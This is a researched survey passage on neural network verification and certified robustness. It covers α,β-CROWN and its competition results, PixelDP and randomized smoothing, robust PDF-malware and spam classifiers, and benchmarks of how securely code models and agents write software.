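Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three classifiers of small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per property. On the classifier that took longest to verify, Beta-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3% of the properties. An older branch-and-bound method that used a linear solver averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36%. Beta-CROWN examined far more pieces per property, about 208,000 compared with 1,000, but was faster because it spent well under a millisecond on each instead of more than two seconds. Part of its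 advantage came from running on graphics processors, since the best rival that also used them averaged 309 seconds.

Beta-CROWN is also useful when it stops before settling every piece. On one digit classifier, it proved 70.5% of the test images safe, at 21 seconds per image. A method based on a tighter but much slower approximation had proved 43.4% safe, at more than 20 hours per image. Attacks showed that no verifier could prove more than 76.5% safe. On one of the photograph classifiers, almost a fifth of the images remained undecided, a larger share than on the digit classifier. Beta-CROWN proved 46.5% safe, and attacks succeeded on 35%.

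*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then added cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that rule out some of the impossible combinations of values that straight-line approximations allow. Its method, GCP-CROWN, uses a standard solver on ordinary processors to generate these conditions while graphics processors handle the splitting. GCP-CROWN verified twice as many instances of one difficult benchmark as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition.

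### α,β-CROWN and the competition

α,β-CROWN combines these methods in one tool. Huan Zhang led the multi-university team behind it, and Wang, Zhang and Kaidi Xu share first authorship of both Beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. The developers' account of the tool in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to CROWN and doesn't mention ReluVal or Neurify. By then, the team entering the competition was entirely at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and neither Wang nor Jana was on it.

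The tool won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify*, slides by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues on one of its newer components. It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 main benchmarks gets 100.

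| Selected tools, main track, 2026 | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | Of these, properties proved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |

Two people at Stony Brook University built the surprise runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck optimizes slopes in the style of α-CROWN and has its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. A newcomer with a coding agent can now nearly match a tool that a specialist team has developed for years, at least when the team has published its methods.

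Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple looks for violations with a standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total, but it also ran without a graphics processor.

Engineers can now use α,β-CROWN through commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates it on the networks that ReluVal checked in 2018.

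### What remains out of reach

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track, but that is no guide to neural networks in general, because the entrants vote on which benchmarks to include. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable settings), accounts for only 18 of the 3,373 instances. Some other networks have more than 60 million parameters, but only two to five of their inputs vary. The networks in the benchmark devoted to vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than 80,000.

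Many of the properties concern small, independent changes to the pixels of one image. Others concern advice for avoiding collisions, power systems, or the stability of a controller. A new specification format allows properties that involve several networks.

Beta-CROWN's mathematics is sound, but its code can contain mistakes. These are hard to notice when no other tool can check a verifier's result. To test for them, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 planted violations that ordinary attacks would miss. They found bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and another verifier, Marabou. Huan Zhang, α,β-CROWN's lead developer, was one of the authors.

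Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but networks run with limited precision, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network. ReluVal and Neurify rounded every limit outwards to avoid making the range too narrow. Ladner and colleagues want competitors to eventually supply proofs that others can check.

Such proofs are still well out of reach for large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to verify which token (a word or part of one) GPT-2 would predict next when the input changes very slightly. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and Llama-2 has more than fifty times as many. The check succeeded for 54% of samples, but some of the claimed guarantees were false, and widening the safety margin enough to remove them cut the rate to 40%. The researchers chose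 that margin by experiment, so even the 40% is not proven in the sense that ReluVal's results are.

### From proofs to code-writing models

After his doctorate, Wang went back to testing, this time of language models that write code. He was joint first author of *ReCode* (2022), a benchmark of how well such models perform when their prompts are changed in harmless ways. It applies the principle of the group's early image tests to code. ReCode has more than 30 such changes, which alter the task description, the function's name, or the code's syntax and layout. It then runs the model's program to check whether it still works. Human reviewers confirmed that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning.

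On ReCode's strictest measure, which tests the worst case, a model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds on all five altered versions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which reprints the evaluation, reports that CodeGen was the most robust of the 6-billion-parameter models on this measure. CodeGen was also the best of them on the unaltered tasks. Those models are now several generations old.

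Wang lists no papers after 2023 on his old homepage. The most likely later one is *Parallel-SFT*, though the Shiqi Wang named on it may be a different person.

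## Classifiers with guaranteed robustness: Mathias Lécuyer and Yizheng Chen

Mathias Lécuyer and Yizheng Chen designed classifiers for certified robustness, a guarantee that no change to the input up to a stated size alters the model's answer. Lécuyer's method adds random noise to the network's calculations, and Chen's changes how the network is trained. Wang's verifiers, by contrast, try to prove properties of networks that have already been trained.

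### PixelDP: treating an image as a database

Lécuyer's method, PixelDP, borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Someone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one could work out the last by subtraction. Adding random noise to the count prevents this.

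A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A larger ε lets each record change the probability more, and δ allows a small additional change.

Lécuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied differential privacy to images by treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, replaces the condition that two databases differ in one record with the condition that two images differ by a small total amount. It uses only the mathematics of differential privacy and does not protect anyone's privacy.

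The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The average of such a score equals the area under the curve of P(score > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Differential privacy limits how much each of those probabilities can change, so it also limits the average:

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ,

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The same inequality holds with x and x′ swapped. If δ is zero, an attacker can therefore at most divide the top label's average score by e^ε and multiply a rival's by e^ε. For general δ, the top label is safe if

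top score > e^(2ε) · runner-up score + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the top score must exceed e², or about 7.39, times the runner-up. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 pass because the worst attack would lower 0.8 to 0.294 and raise 0.1 to 0.272, leaving the top label ahead. Scores of 0.7 and 0.1 fail because 0.7 could drop to 0.258, below 0.272. The test is sound but incomplete, so failing it doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

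The randomness comes from a noise layer near the start of the network. For Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, its standard deviation is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · L / ε,

where L is the size of attack the network should withstand and Δ is the most that the layers before the noise can magnify a change in the input. Ordinary training would tend to increase Δ until the noise no longer mattered, so PixelDP holds it fixed.

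The layers after the noise can be of any kind, because no calculation on differentially private values can undo the guarantee. This made PixelDP much more widely applicable than the verifiers of the time. For ImageNet, Lécuyer and colleagues put the noise in a small separate network, which they attached to the front of Inception-v3, an existing Google classifier.

Nobody can compute the exact average scores of such a network, so PixelDP estimates them by running the network many times with fresh noise, and allows for the error in the estimate. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and more runs reduce that chance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a certificate typically took 300 runs and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run.

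The noise also costs accuracy, even on images that nobody has attacked:

| Dataset | No defense | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% |

The L = 0.1 network for ImageNet classified 59% of test images correctly with a guarantee against attacks smaller than 0.09. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP certified about 60% of test images against attacks of size 0.1. Lécuyer and colleagues believed these were the first certified results for networks and datasets as large as Inception and ImageNet.

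The attacks it rules out are very small, though. An attack's size is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the image's values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.1 could change one value by about 25 of its 255 levels, or every value in the image by about a twentieth of a level. In practice the network withstood larger attacks than its certificate covered. An attack of size 0.5 cut the undefended network's accuracy on ImageNet to 11%, while the L = 0.1 network stayed above 60%.

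### Randomized smoothing

PixelDP's inequality must hold for every differentially private procedure, so it is more conservative than necessary for a particular kind of noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, dropped the privacy argument and worked directly with Gaussian noise added to the image. Their classifier returns the label that the underlying network outputs most often across the noisy copies.

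They asked which network, among all those that would produce the observed label frequencies, would be easiest to fool. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the attack. A guarantee that holds for this worst case holds for every network, and gives a safe radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the top two labels. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

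With σ = 0.5 and frequencies of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. PixelDP's condition, with the most favorable ε and δ, gives about 0.195 for the same numbers. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the frequencies alone.

Their name for the technique, randomized smoothing, has replaced PixelDP's. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "one of the cleanest certified defenses". On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these results, using the best noise level for each radius:

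| Attack size | Correct with a guarantee | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Even an attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 color image, changes each value by only a third of a level. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Classifying an image without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Bound propagation gives proofs without that chance of error, but in 2019 smoothing was the only certified defense that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet images.

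### Lécuyer's later research

At the University of British Columbia, Lécuyer returned to differential privacy because it has precise rules for combining several noisy measurements. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, applied those rules to a classifier that looks at an image more than once. Two looks with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ carry the same guarantee as one look with noise σ, where

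1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Two looks at a noise level of 0.71 are equivalent to one at 0.5, even if the second look depends on the result of the first. Lyu and colleagues use the first look to create a mask that dims irrelevant parts of the image. If an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, dimming some pixels reduces the total change the attacker can make to the masked image, so the second look needs less noise. The mask doesn't help when the limit is on the total size of the change, because the attacker can concentrate the change on the pixels that aren't dimmed.

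The largest improvement came on a test designed to suit masking, with CIFAR-10 images pasted onto larger backgrounds. At the highest noise level and largest size reported, accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative. On a more natural task, judging whether the mouth in a face photograph was slightly open, the method raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% for changes of about one brightness level per pixel. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the gain was at most 1.6 percentage points. Certification took roughly twice as long.

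*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture in many small steps. Earlier researchers had used these models to clean up the noisy image before classifying it. Lécuyer's team instead starts from pure noise and steers each step towards the input image, counting every step as another noisy look at the input. A "privacy filter" adds up these looks and stops the steering when the total reaches a fixed limit.

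So far the evidence for an improvement is weak. On 250 ImageNet images with a noise level of 1.5, the best version certified 46.8%, compared with 45.6% for the best rival, a difference of three images. At a noise level of 1.0, an older and simpler method did better. The reported certificates are also for a radius of zero, so they show that the classifier predicted the right label with confidence, but not that it could withstand a larger attack.

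Lécuyer has also worked on privacy itself. In 2021 he published a paper on privacy filters and odometers (running totals of the privacy lost so far) for training neural networks on personal data. Lyu and colleagues suggest that future defenses could use odometers to adjust their noise to each image.

### Chen: what an attacker may change in a PDF

Limits on pixel changes make sense for images because an altered stop sign still has to look like a stop sign. But a malware author can add a thousand pages to a malicious PDF or delete most of its metadata, as long as the file still opens and the attack still runs.

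In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen and her co-authors measured changes to a PDF by its structure, which is a tree of objects. The classifier's input is a list of 3,514 yes-or-no entries that record which paths exist in the tree. Changing the metadata branch can flip at most four of these entries, while changing the pages branch can flip up to 1,195. The researchers count both as a distance of one, because each affects only one of the 42 branches directly under the root in their data.

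They then defined permitted attacks, such as any insertions within one branch or any deletions within one branch. Some of the resulting files would no longer work as malware, but including them made the guarantee stronger. During training, they minimized the ordinary error plus an upper limit on the worst error that a permitted attack could cause. They computed that limit using the symbolic interval bounds developed for ReluVal and Neurify.

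The table gives the share of about 3,400 malicious test files that they could prove safe against each attack:

| Training | Deletions, one branch | Insertions, one branch | Insertions anywhere | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.25% | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |
| On sample attacks | 98.51% | 0% | 0% | 0.15% |
| On proved bounds, one branch | 99.68% | 91.86% | 0% | 0.56% |
| On proved bounds, one branch and anywhere | 99.03% | 99.00% | 88.99% | 1.89% |

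A zero in the table means no proof succeeded, but actual attacks may still fail. The classifier in the second row still caught 84.6% of the files when the researchers attacked it with insertions in one branch.

The rise in false positives matters because most PDFs are harmless. For a mail service that scans a million harmless PDFs a day, the third classifier would increase daily false alarms from about 700 to 5,600. These figures are rough because the test set had only 2,698 harmless files, and the false positive rates of 0.07% and 0.56% come from two and fifteen files respectively.

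Chen and her co-authors also tested the classifiers against attacks that ignored the permitted limits. One attack mutated real malware at random, kept the most promising versions and used a sandbox to check that they still worked. It got every file past the third classifier, but needed up to 475 changes to the input list, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Another attack hid malicious code in harmless PDFs. It evaded the third classifier every time and the fourth about half the time.

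The fourth classifier held up best against an attack designed around its defenses, still catching 44% of files after three weeks. The researchers partly attributed this to the attack getting stuck and expected a better version to evade detection more often. Training on simple properties therefore made evasion harder, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who makes changes those properties don't cover.

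### Properties that hold for every input

Each of these guarantees covers only one input and its variants, as the group's image proofs do, but new malware may look nothing like the test set. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to satisfy properties over all possible inputs.

One of these properties is monotonicity, meaning that raising a chosen feature alone never lowers the suspicion score. Formally, if x and x′ differ only in feature j and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then F(x) ≤ F(x′). The direction can also be reversed, as when Chen and colleagues required that extra followers never raise a Twitter account's suspicion score. They chose this rule because followers cost money, so a spammer who wants to lower the score by changing the follower count has to buy more.

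A second property covers features that are easy to change, such as how often an account tweets. If the classifier is at least 98% confident that an account is malicious, changing any one of these features must not make it label the account benign. The classifier can still use these features in borderline cases.

Proving these properties for a large neural network would be very hard. Chen and colleagues instead used sets of if-then rules similar to decision trees, which a standard integer-programming solver can check. One of their examples detects websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency. The number of background processes, called web workers, should never lower the suspicion score. Training then proceeds as follows:

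1. The solver looks for a violation and finds that a site with one worker scores higher than an otherwise identical site with three.
2. The training program adds a constraint that the first score must not exceed the second.
3. It replaces the sharp rules with smooth curves, much as NEUZZ does with program branches, and uses gradients to improve accuracy while obeying the constraint.
4. It turns the curves back into sharp rules, and the solver checks again.

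The loop repeats until the solver proves that no violations remain. The program then adds more rules to improve accuracy and repairs any new violations. It can fail if the constraints contradict one another, but Chen and colleagues report that it found accurate classifiers in practice.

For Twitter spam accounts, enforcing five properties at once reduced the share of spammers caught from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised false positives from 2.3% to 2.4%. For cryptocurrency mining, enforcing four properties left detection at 100% but raised false positives from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training classifiers with these properties took a median of 25 minutes for the smallest dataset and three days for the largest, compared with about a minute for an ordinary classifier.

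These classifiers had between 7 and 25 input features, and the guarantees depend on people judging correctly which features are expensive to fake. Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts to identify those features. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for those with longer names. If the market changes, the proof will still hold, but the classifier may no longer deter anyone.

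### Language models and vulnerable code

Chen later studied whether language models can find or avoid software vulnerabilities. PrimeVul, the dataset introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), tests whether a model can recognize a vulnerable function. It has more accurate labels than earlier datasets and a more realistic mix of safe and vulnerable code. Its main score is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when false alarms are limited to at most 0.5% of safe functions. The limit is sensible because developers soon ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

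The code models of the time scored badly on PrimeVul, which *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) describes as a major problem for the field. PrimeVul is still in use, for example in *SecCodePRM* (2026), but the seven models in the original study are now mainly of historical interest.

*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025), a more recent benchmark from Chen, tests whether models write secure code themselves. It contains 318 tasks from 27 real C and C++ projects. Each task is a function in which developers once fixed a vulnerability, with the code around the fix removed. The model has to fill the gap without any hint about security. The completed code must pass the project's own tests and must not crash on an input that used to crash the program.

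| System | Works and is secure | Works | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands agent with o3 | 53.5% | 76.4% | 67.9% |
| OpenHands agent with GPT-5 | 51.3% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 alone | 39.3% | 54.1% | 61.3% |

Being able to explore the whole project mainly helped agents write code that works. GPT-5's share of working solutions rose by 25.5 percentage points inside OpenHands, while its share of secure ones rose by only 4.7. Even the best system left the vulnerability in three in ten of its working solutions. "Secure" here means only that one known input no longer crashes the program.

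The percentages Shen and colleagues reported are probably out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since their tests. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), newer models write fewer vulnerabilities, but still a non-negligible number. The study examines one possible cause, that agents copy flaws from the code around them. It gives agents each task in two versions of a project, where similar code elsewhere in the project is more secure in one version than in the other. If agents follow the less secure examples, they can repeat old vulnerabilities in new code.
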